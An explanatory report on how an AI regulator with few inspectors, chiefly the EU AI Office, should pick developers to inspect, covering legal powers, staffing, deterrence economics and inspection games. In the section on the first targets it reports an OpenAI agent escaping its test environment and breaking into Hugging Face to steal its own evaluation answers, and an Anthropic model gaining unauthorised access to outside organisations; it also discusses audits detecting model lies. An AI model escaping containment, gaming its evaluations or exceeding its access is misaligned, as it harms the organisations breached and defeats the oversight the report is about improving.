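# How an AI regulator with few inspectors should choose which developers to inspect

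## Which AI regulators must choose whom to inspect, and with what powers

An AI regulator is a public body that checks whether companies developing artificial intelligence obey the law. Much of that work is inspection, which here means any examination of a developer by the regulator or on its behalf, whether a written request for documents, a test of the model or a visit to the company's offices. Close inspection takes time and scarce specialists, so a regulator must choose which developers to inspect closely each year. Tax authorities, factory inspectorates and nuclear safeguards agencies have faced the same choice for decades. The choice became a practical one for AI in August 2026, when the European Union's regulator gained its enforcement powers and, within the month, picked its first targets.

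The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on them. Every "provider", meaning a company that puts such a model on the European market, must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models "with systemic risk" (broadly, those whose training took the most computing power) must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of older models generally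 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor.

### What an inspection can consist of

The lightest form of inspection is the information request. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. The provider does most of the work, and a few officials can send one set of questions to dozens of companies, so this is the only kind of inspection a small office can use on nearly everyone at once. However, the regulator sees only what the provider writes down.

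Document review takes more work because somebody has to read the risk assessments and training summaries, compare them with what the company has said elsewhere, and judge whether they are any good. Outsiders can do a small version of this. For *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded 38 published training summaries, mostly at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Just finding the summaries took a lot of manual searching.

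In a model evaluation, the regulator or an expert it appoints tests the model itself, for example to see whether it will help with a cyberattack. Article 92 of the Act permits this, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. Besides the access customers get through an API, the interface by which outside software sends a model its questions, the Commission can demand the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test as it happens. The regulator needs engineers who can design tests, secure systems for holding what it receives, and experts with no recent ties to the industry. The Commission must look at an expert's contracts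 with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulator also needs to be able to get access in practice, not only in law. Before the powers took effect, the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

The site visit is the most intrusive form of inspection, and the AI Office can use it only in limited cases. The Office gained a right of entry through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, published by ai-act-law.eu, lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them and a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. The article applies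 to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and only to some of them. These include systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, which the law firm CMS published when the Commission first proposed the change. The articles on models themselves contain no right of entry. The premises must also be in the Union, and most leading developers train their models elsewhere. Interviews can partly substitute for visits, since the Commission reserves the right to question company staff during investigations, as Fortune (2026) reported.

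### From a conversation to a fine

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges with providers about how they manage risk. The Office may turn to these formal powers where dialogue falls short. The law puts the powers in a rough order. The Office can test a model to check compliance only after it has gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient, so it cannot start by picking a provider at random and demanding the weights.

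The Office may also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate the risk itself, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the Office. The phrase "in particular" seems to allow evaluations that no alert has prompted, and perhaps some chosen at random. The Office would still have to consult the board of member states first and explain its reasons to the provider.

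If an inspection finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission tell the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk found by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on an initial finding of infringement, before formal proceedings open. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalls on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. "The AI Act is fully enforced," he said, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") (Cornelißen, 2026).

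Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million. Smaller companies face the fixed €15 million limit, which is 30% of annual turnover for a developer with €50 million. The maximum fine is therefore largest, relative to size, for small companies, although the Commission must keep any actual fine proportionate. The same limits apply to a provider that ignores an information request, answers it misleadingly or refuses access for an evaluation.

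### Few inspectors, an uncertain number of providers

About half the staff of the Commission's AI Office work in the two teams closest to enforcement, and perhaps forty people could take part in testing a model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who counted 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament similar numbers in a reply reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández): more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. The Next Web put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36.

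The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Apart from needing money, the AI Office has difficulty finding specialists who hold European citizenship and will move to Brussels, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, said it had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

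The number of providers has to be inferred. AIAL found 39 public training summaries by early August and thought that another 20 models lacked one, but one company may have several models and summaries. The Commission sent its first letters to more than 30 companies, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so there are at least that many providers. Some may be hard to reach: AIAL could find only one Chinese provider that had published a summary, MiniMax, though DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models.

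### The first choice of targets

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The news outlet Euractiv, reporting two days later, also placed the requests in that week. Other reports carry later dates because they describe later announcements. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared on 1 September. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing that day, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

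The best evidence of how the Office chose is Virkkunen's interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"). Virkkunen said that some makers of the "most advanced" models received questions about security: how they prevent the theft of a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. Not every such maker received these questions, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some over the preceding months. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. These companies had not published the required form on training data, or had not answered informal requests about copyright.

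Earlier participation therefore counted in both groups. Companies that had stayed silent were put on the list for copyright, and a record of close dialogue could keep a company off it for security. Mätzler instead describes one request to providers, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, but the division of subjects is the same.

Both criteria have some merit. A missing form is visible from outside, so the Office could build the copyright list with almost no effort and be nearly sure that each letter concerned a real gap. Officials may also learn little from one more questionnaire after months of talking to a developer. The exemption for dialogue is more debatable. A developer can talk readily with officials and still be in breach, and the threat of a fine for a misleading answer applies most clearly to a formal request. If developers learn that friendly contact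 spares them formal questions, they have a reason to keep the contact friendly whether or not they comply.

A third criterion, whether a developer's models have caused a security incident, emerged in the autumn. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to steal the answers to its own evaluation. In a separate case, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. German-language outlets had reported similar news from 9 October, beginning with Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells Euronews' story, the Office had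 asked both companies for information after judging the documents they volunteered to be insufficient.

These requests may not have been new. Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, which closely matches the list given to Euractiv in August. The October reports may simply have named two recipients of letters that the Office had sent weeks before.

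An incident is a natural reason to inspect, but the law may not cover it. The Act generally exempts tests that a developer runs before releasing a model, so it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face break-in, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Office may have had excellent grounds to ask questions but no violation to punish. Choosing by incident also means waiting for one. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early use of the powers, argued to Soares against waiting. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate its few people on the small number of providers with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological or loss-of-control risks just because there had been no visible warning.

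### The American states

American state laws rely more on disclosure than on inspection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to do so, but the law creates no team of inspectors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives oversight to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can sue under that law too. In Illinois, private firms will examine developers. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

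### Three purposes that pull apart

Regulators inspect for at least three purposes, and a good target for one can be a poor target for another. Whether the AI Office chose well in August therefore depends on what it wanted the letters to achieve.

One purpose of inspection is deterrence, which means that developers comply because they expect the regulator to catch and penalise violations. Deterrence works even on developers that the inspector never visits. An inspection serves this purpose when the prospect of it changes developers' conduct, though the visit itself may well find nothing. Touzet told Soares that roughly the first half-year of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years", which is a claim about deterrence because it concerns what every developer will come to expect.

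Another purpose of inspection is to find violations and get them fixed. The benefit then comes from correcting problems at the developer inspected, so the regulator should choose developers where it is most likely to find a serious problem that it can get fixed. The copyright letters fit this purpose well.

Regulators also inspect to learn how common violations are. Without some idea of that, a regulator cannot tell whether its rules work or whether it is looking in the right places. To estimate this, it needs to examine developers it has no particular reason to suspect. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the AI Office picked any company on that basis. Letters to firms that have published no training summary can reveal a good deal about those firms, but they don't show whether other firms' summaries match what those firms did.

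### An example regulator

The conflict is easier to see with a hypothetical regulator that oversees 40 developers, 5 large and 35 small, and has the staff for 8 full inspections a year. Each inspection consists of a document review and an evaluation of the developer's main model. These proportions are plausible for Europe. More than 30 companies received letters in August, and the AI Office's safety team has 38 people. If they all did nothing but inspect, 8 inspections a year would allow almost five person-years per inspection.

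Suppose first that the regulator chooses by a plain lottery, with a fresh draw each year. Each developer's inspection probability, the chance that the regulator inspects it in a given year, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. A developer can expect one inspection every five years on average, but it has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵, or 33%) of going five years without any. If it releases a new main model every six months, it will release ten in five years, and the regulator will test one of them on average.

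Suppose the regulator now knows that ten of the small developers have failed to publish a required document. Five of those ten are also breaking a safety rule, as are three of the other thirty developers, which include all the large ones. So 8 of the 40 developers, or 20%, are breaking the safety rule, though the regulator does not know this. For simplicity, this example assumes that an inspection always finds any violation.

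A regulator that wants to find and fix violations should send all eight inspections to the ten developers with missing documents. It will find four violations on average, against 1.6 from the lottery. (This counts all violations as equal. If one at a large developer could do a hundred times the harm, the answer might change completely.)

The same eight inspections are nearly useless for estimating how common violations are, because they will suggest a rate of about 50% when the true rate among all developers is 20%. The lottery's estimate is right on average but imprecise. In about one year in seven, all eight developers it picks will happen to be compliant, and inspectors will find no violations.

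Suppose the regulator wants to deter violations, and the ten developers with missing documents are too short-staffed and disorganised for any threat to change what they do this year. The other thirty follow the safety rule partly because they think someone might check. Once they notice that inspectors visit only companies with missing documents, they can publish the document and stop worrying about the safety rule. To keep them complying, the regulator should spread its eight inspections over these thirty, which gives each a 27% chance of a visit. Those inspections will find fewer than one violation a year on average.

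## How likely and how thorough an inspection must be to deter a violation

The chance of inspection needed to deter a developer depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule and what it would lose if inspectors found out, so a 27% chance may deter one developer but not another. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways, so explaining crime requires no special theory of criminals. Most economic work on inspection starts from this argument.

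An AI developer could gain by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a model without a safety test that would have delayed it for months. The regulator may not inspect that year, and an inspection may not find the violation. The developer pays a fine if inspectors find the violation, and otherwise keeps the gain and pays nothing. By this argument, the developer obeys the rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is at least as large as the gain.

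Let p be the inspection probability, d the detection rate (the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there), F the fine and g the gain. The threat of inspection deters the violation if

p × d × F ≥ g

Becker uses a single probability of conviction where this formula uses p × d. An inspector needs to treat p and d separately because p rises with the number of inspections, while d rises with the work that goes into each one.

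The formula assumes that the developer knows p, d and F, that the fine is its only possible loss, and that it can pay. It also assumes that the developer cares only about the average result, so a small chance of a huge fine is no worse than a large chance of a modest one if the average fine is the same. Allingham and Sandmo applied the same kind of reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their basic model, taxpayers know the audit rate and the penalty for certain (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*).

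Since only the product matters, a regulator could in principle inspect almost nobody and impose enormous fines. This would save money, because inspectors must be paid and a larger fine costs almost nothing extra. But Becker noted that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, and that society may dislike a system that ruins a few offenders and lets the rest go free. Offenders' attitudes to risk also matter. Those who dislike risk respond more to a rise in the fine than to an equal percentage rise in the probability, and the reverse is true of those who like risk. An AI regulator in Europe has little room for this trade because the AI Act caps the fine, so it has to work with p and d.

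### What the example regulator can deter

Suppose the example regulator (5 large developers, 35 small ones and 8 full inspections a year) finds 80% of the violations at the developers it inspects and always imposes the maximum fine. The maximum is €300 million for each large developer, with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for each small one.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
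| Gain from the violation | €10 million | €50 million |
| Maximum fine | €15 million | €300 million |
| Expected penalty if p is 20% | €2.4 million | €48 million |
| Inspection probability needed to deter | 83% | 21% |

If the regulator spreads its eight inspections evenly, every developer has a 20% chance of a visit and none has a reason to comply. Large developers expect to lose €48 million from a violation, slightly less than the €50 million they expect to gain. For small developers, the expected loss is far below the gain.

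Concentrating inspections on fewer developers works much better. Giving each of the five large developers a 21% chance of inspection takes just over one inspection a year on average. That leaves almost seven, enough to give eight small developers the 83% chance needed to deter them. The same staff then deter 13 developers, although the other 27 can break the rule without risking inspection. To deter all 40, the regulator would need a little over 30 inspections a year.

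The large developers come first because deterring them takes less inspection work. A large developer's fine is twenty times as large as a small developer's, but its gain from a violation is only five times as large. Deterring a large developer would therefore take as much work as deterring a small one only if each inspection took four times as much work.

These results depend heavily on the size of the fine. If the regulator usually imposes half the maximum, it takes a 42% chance of inspection to deter the large developers, and no amount of inspecting will deter the small ones, because even a small developer inspected every year would expect to lose only €6 million. At the full fine, that expected loss rises to €12 million, so fines still cannot deter a small developer that stands to gain €13 million.

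Orders to withdraw or change a model help deter violations because they can take away the gain. If a developer caught in a violation loses the whole gain on top of the fine, the condition becomes p × d × (F + g) ≥ g. An 18% chance of inspection is then enough to deter a large developer, and a 50% chance is enough to deter a small one. The even lottery that deterred nobody now deters all the large developers, and a concentrated plan can deter those and 14 small ones. In practice, an order will recover only part of the gain, since the developer has usually earned some of it before the inspectors arrive.

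The gain and the probability must also refer to the same period. A developer that replaces its main model every six months decides twice a year whether to violate the rules. If inspectors come only once a year and test only the current model, a 21% yearly chance becomes about 10% for each model. To deter a violation worth €50 million on each model, the regulator would have to double the yearly chance or also examine the records of retired models.

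### Concentrating inspections or spreading them

Concentration works in the example because effort spent on a threat too weak to deter anyone is wasted. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, illustrate this with taxpayers who each gain $100 from a false deduction and risk a $1,000 penalty. If the tax office audits everyone at a rate of 6%, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12% of people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, taxpayers in that group face an expected penalty of $120 and stop cheating, while the rest continue to cheat.

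The same applies to the small developers. After the large developers are covered, seven inspections remain for 35 small firms. Spreading them evenly would give each firm a 20% chance of inspection, which is too low to deter violations. The regulator can instead concentrate them on eight firms. It hardly matters which eight, and they need not be more suspicious than the rest.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, give a starker case. Half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half will unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, 50 people commit crimes. If they check everyone with brown eyes (half the population) and no one else, only 25 do, even though eye colour has nothing to do with crime. They also prove that, in a population whose members look alike to the police, the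 best plan never needs more than two rates of checking. The example regulator uses three (83%, 21% and zero) only because it can tell large developers from small ones.

Concentrating inspections is not always right, though, and the example may overstate its benefit by assuming that every small developer has the same gain. Suppose instead that 20 of the 35 would gain only €2 million from the violation, and that the regulator can't tell which. A 17% chance of inspection is enough to deter those 20. The regulator can give every small developer that chance with about six inspections and still cover the large ones, which deters 25 developers in all, compared with 13 under the concentrated plan.

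Whether to spread inspections or concentrate them therefore depends on how the gains from a violation vary among developers. Eeckhout and colleagues show that spreading is best when each further rise in the probability of inspection deters fewer people than the one before. This tends to happen if many developers could gain a little from a violation and few could gain a lot. If most would gain a similar, fairly large amount, the regulator should concentrate its inspections. Nobody has published good figures on what AI developers gain by breaking safety rules, so a regulator would have to guess.

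Lando and Shavell add three practical conditions. Developers in the favoured group must know that they are in it, since a threat they don't know about can't deter them. They must not be able to leave it easily. And the number of inspectors must be more or less fixed, because a regulator that could hire freely at a constant cost would extend any level of inspection that was worthwhile in one group to all the others. The EU's AI Office fits the last condition fairly well because it has difficulty hiring. The condition about leaving is more doubtful. A small developer can't make itself large to escape, but if the favoured group changes every January, a developer might hold back a risky release until its year is over. That would be expensive in a market where models become outdated within months, so perhaps few would do it.

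Belgian speed checks provide some evidence of how much concentrating inspections reduces violations. Police in the province of Eastern Flanders announced in advance six-hour periods of radar controls on specific stretches of motorway. Eeckhout and colleagues studied records of 6.5 million vehicles from 2000 to 2003. The police rotated the announcements fairly mechanically and fixed them at least a month ahead, so drivers on announced stretches were probably much like drivers elsewhere. An announcement raised a driver's chance of passing a radar from 1–2% to 20–24%. Speeding fell by 2–19%, depending on the road and the statistical method.

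That is a small response to an inspection probability at least fourteen times as high. Only 3 to 5% of drivers were speeding enough for a ticket to begin with, and they may have been the hardest to deter. Some presumably missed the announcement. AI developers would be unlikely to miss a letter from their regulator, but the result still suggests that some violations may continue even when inspection is as likely as the formula requires.

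From 2002, the police also had a yearly ticket budget more than double the 2000 level. They announced controls far more often and kept the intensity of each about the same, as the theory recommends. An AI regulator that gained inspectors would likewise do better to bring more small developers up to 83% than to visit the same eight more often. With 16 inspections a year, the example regulator could deter 17 small developers.

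A regulator can concentrate its inspections on particular subjects as well as particular firms. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares speed traps with school exams and concludes that pupils who find learning costly should be told what the exam will cover. Otherwise the syllabus is so long, and any one topic so unlikely to come up, that they may not study at all. The equivalent for a regulator would be to tell small developers that this year's inspections will cover only how they protect their model weights. Eeckhout and colleagues object that leaving everything else unchecked is generally wasteful, and that keeping a small chance of a question on the rest usually works better. A developer that knew its risk assessments would not be inspected for a year could stop doing them.

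A regulator can deter violations without announcing its full inspection plan. Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran checkpoints for drunk drivers without officially announcing them, varying their frequency and location at random as part of an experiment. Night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, point out that if offenders take time to learn where the police are, the police can work intensively in the most productive place in the meantime. A regulator can also announce each group's probability of being inspected and draw the names by lot, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

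### How thorough each inspection should be

The example has so far used a fixed detection rate of 80%. A real regulator can choose between a few deep inspections and many shallow ones, and the best choice depends on how quickly the detection rate rises with the effort put into each inspection.

Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied how an inspector should divide a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time among independent inspectees. Their analysis was for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If each additional week of work raises the chance of detection by more than the last, the inspector should put all the effort into one inspectee chosen at random. If each additional week raises it by less, the inspector should spread the effort over all of them.

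Whether an inspector should split time between developers or spend it all on one chosen at random depends on how much a shorter inspection would uncover. Suppose an inspector has ten weeks for two developers, and ten weeks at one developer would certainly uncover a violation. If violations are well hidden, five weeks might uncover one only 25% of the time. Splitting the time equally would then give each violator a 25% chance of being caught, while tossing a coin and spending all ten weeks at one developer would give each a 50% chance. If the easiest checks find most problems, five weeks might uncover a violation 70% of the time. Splitting the time would then give each violator a 70% chance of being caught, compared with 50% for the coin toss.

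The example regulator's inspections must also be thorough enough to deter small developers. Suppose it replaces its 8 full inspections with 16 half-length ones. If these find 70% of violations, it can deter all 5 large developers and 15 small ones, up from 8 small ones before. If they find 60%, it still deters the large developers but none of the small ones. A small developer that risks €15 million to gain €10 million will take the risk unless its chance of being caught is at least two in three, and inspections that find 60% of violations can't make the chance that high, even with a visit every year.

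The best evidence on how AI audit results change with the auditor's effort comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much access each probe had to the audited model's internals, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was. They scored two of their three tasks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

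In one of those tasks, the probe had to detect whether a developer was answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. With access only to the model's final answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of how much data or computing power it used. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers added more. Additional queries improved detection up to about 100 per model but helped little after that.

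Another task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. In the remaining task, measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, the results depended mostly on queries and computing power and hardly at all on access.

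More inspection effort mostly brings diminishing returns, but for some violations it brings none until the auditor has access to the model's internals. If real inspections are like this, the regulator should get this access at every developer it inspects, stop fairly soon afterwards, and move on to the next. An inspection that examines only the model's answers could be useless against a developer that falsifies them.

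This interpretation needs some caution because the models in the manipulation and fairness tasks were tiny classifiers trained for the research, and layers of access don't measure an inspector's time. Once a developer has handed over the weights, inspecting a second layer takes almost no extra work. Deeper inspection can also fail in a way that the simple theory leaves out. The lie-detecting probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds, and additional data often made their performance on new kinds worse.

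Actual inspections may fall well short of the minimum effort required. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Their work took at most 18 person-days, while each full inspection by the example regulator could take almost five person-years.

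### Evidence that inspections change conduct

Danish tax officials have run perhaps the cleanest test of whether a higher chance of audit improves compliance, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). They took a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers, thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half alone. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to people chosen at random from both halves. People who received a letter reported more income of the kind that only they could report, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher audit probability. Because the officials assigned the letters at random, the stated probability must have made the difference.

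The experiment in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported to the tax office, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. People hardly ever try to evade tax when the authority already holds an independent record, because it will almost certainly notice a false return. Most of what an AI developer tells its regulator about its safety testing is like income that only the taxpayer reports, because nobody else holds a record of it.

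The depth of an inspection also seems to matter. In the United States, tax officials now do about 85% of individual audits by post, at an average cost of $564, compared with $6,418 for an audit in person. Beer and colleagues compared self-employed people whose 2014 returns the tax office had audited (over 3,000 in person and almost 14,000 by post) with about 360,000 whose returns it had not. Officials had picked most of the audited people because their returns looked risky, so the researchers matched the groups on more than 200 variables, including the office's risk scores. Matching gives weaker evidence than choosing people to audit at random would.

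In-person audits raised the tax that people later reported by 42% if the audit began before they filed their next return, and by 21% if it began afterwards. Late postal audits raised reported tax by 26% in the following year, or $1,294, more than twice the cost of such an audit. Early postal audits lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. The researchers could not explain the difference.

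A questionnaire from the AI Office resembles a postal audit, and a model evaluation resembles one in person. The American figures suggest that cheap inspections can be excellent value but can also backfire. The weaker results may be partly because people don't take postal audits seriously. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had been audited by post said they had not been audited. A large AI developer's lawyers would recognise a formal request for what it was, but the developer might still conclude that a regulator which only sends questions is unlikely to do anything else.

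### When the threat of a fine is not enough

These results contradict the formula's premise that taxpayers know the audit rate. If they knew it for certain, an audit would give them no reason to report more the next year, but audited taxpayers in both Denmark and America did report more. People evidently estimate the probability from their own experience, and they can get it wrong. In laboratory experiments, some cheat more just after an audit because they think another is unlikely so soon. AI developers have even less experience to learn from, since Europe's regulator has had its powers only since August 2026. A few visible inspections now might change what developers expect far more than the same number would in ten years.

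For a fine to deter a violation, the developer must also be able to pay it. Suppose a start-up's only asset is €5 million in the bank. It can lose at most €5 million, however large a fine the law allows, so with a detection rate of 80% the expected penalty is at most €4 million. A violation worth €10 million is then attractive even if inspectors come every year. A start-up that will fail unless its next model succeeds has even less to lose. Deterring such firms requires a penalty other than a fine, and an order to withdraw the model may be the only effective one.

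Large developers may be easier to deter than the formula implies, because customers, investors and staff can punish them too. If news of a violation would cost a large developer €200 million in lost business, the total penalty rises from €300 million to €500 million and the inspection probability needed falls from 21% to 12.5%, which the even lottery would provide. This depends on the regulator publishing what it finds, and on bad publicity following a violation rather than just an inspection. If the press treats every information request as a scandal, developers that obey the rules suffer as much as those that don't, so the publicity gives nobody a reason to comply.

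A developer can also refuse an inspection. A small developer that has broken the rule expects to lose €12 million if it lets inspectors in, since they have an 80% chance of finding a violation that carries a €15 million fine. If refusing would cost it €8 million and the regulator would then drop the case, it loses less by refusing. The AI Act allows the same maximum fine for refusal as for other breaches, so the regulator can remove this incentive, but only if it is willing to fine a refusal almost as heavily as the violation it suspects.

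The hardest case is a violation that could cause a catastrophe. Under the formula, a fine can deter a violation without matching the harm. A €15 million fine can deter one that would do €100 billion of damage, provided that the developer gains little enough from it. But the formula will sometimes be wrong, because the regulator may underestimate the gain, the developer may misjudge its chances of being caught, or its engineers may break the rule by accident. A few such failures are tolerable with ordinary violations, but even one could be too many when the result is a catastrophe, and a bankrupt developer would pay for almost none of the damage. Becker concludes that both the probability and the punishment should rise with the harm an offence does, which suggests inspecting for the most dangerous violations well beyond the minimum that the formula gives.

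Inspections can also serve a purpose other than deterrence. Economists call it incapacitation, which means preventing harm by taking away the means to do it. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) treats it separately from deterrence. For an AI regulator, incapacitation means getting a dangerous model off the market before it does damage. A threat can't do that, so inspectors have to find the model first, which means going where such models are likely to be.

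## Inspection games: why the choice should be unpredictable

The deterrence condition assumes that the regulator sets the inspection probability and the developer responds to it. But regulators also respond to developers. If inspectors visit the same compliant companies for two years and find no violations, they will want to spend their time elsewhere, and those companies will have less reason to comply.

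An inspection game is a mathematical model of the relationship between an inspector and the party it inspects. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines it as a situation in which an inspectorate checks whether another party follows agreed rules but can't check everything, and the other party may gain from a violation and will plan it around the inspections. This differs from quality control, where nobody is trying to hide the faults.

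Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published what was probably the first inspection game in 1962 and suggested using it to verify a ban on nuclear tests. From 1968, much of the work concerned the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance with that treaty.

### Why neither side can stick to a fixed plan

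Take one large developer from the earlier example. It would gain €50 million from a violation, the fine is €300 million, and an inspection finds 80% of violations. The regulator now has something at stake too. Suppose an inspection costs it €4 million, counting the other work its inspectors could have done, and a violation that nobody finds does €100 million of harm. An inspection that finds the violation prevents all the harm, and the fine goes to the treasury, so the regulator gains nothing from it. The average results, in millions of euros, are these:

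| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −4, developer 0 | Regulator −24, developer −190 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −100, developer +50 |

The −24 is the cost of the inspection plus a 20% chance of missing a violation that does €100 million of harm. The −190 is the €50 million gain minus an average fine of €240 million.

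No cell of the table is stable. If the developer complies, the regulator would rather skip the inspection and save the €4 million. But if the regulator won't inspect, the developer would rather violate. The regulator then wants to inspect, and if it is sure to inspect, the developer wants to comply, so the cycle starts again.

The solution is for each side to choose at random, with odds that make the other side's two options equally good. If the regulator inspects with probability p, a developer that violates gains an average of 50 − 240p, and one that complies gets 0. These are equal when p is 20.8%, the deterrence threshold calculated earlier. If the developer violates with probability q, the regulator's expected loss is 4 + 20q if it inspects and 100q if it doesn't. These are equal when q is 5%.

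At these odds, neither side can do better by changing its plan, so game theorists call the pair of plans an equilibrium. Each side is using a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities. With many similar developers, the 5% can be the share that violate, without any developer choosing at random. The regulator loses €5 million per developer on average, partly from inspection costs and partly from harm.

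### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

Suppose parliament doubles the fine to €600 million. The developer's expected gain from a violation is now 50 − 480p, so the inspection probability that leaves it indifferent falls to 10.4%. The violation rate stays at 5% because it depends on the regulator's costs, which have not changed.

At first, the higher fine leads more developers to comply. Inspectors then find fewer violations, so the regulator keeps moving them to other work until violating is worth the risk again. The regulator ends up inspecting half as often and catching half as many violators. Its average loss is still €5 million, because the added undetected harm cancels out the savings on inspections.

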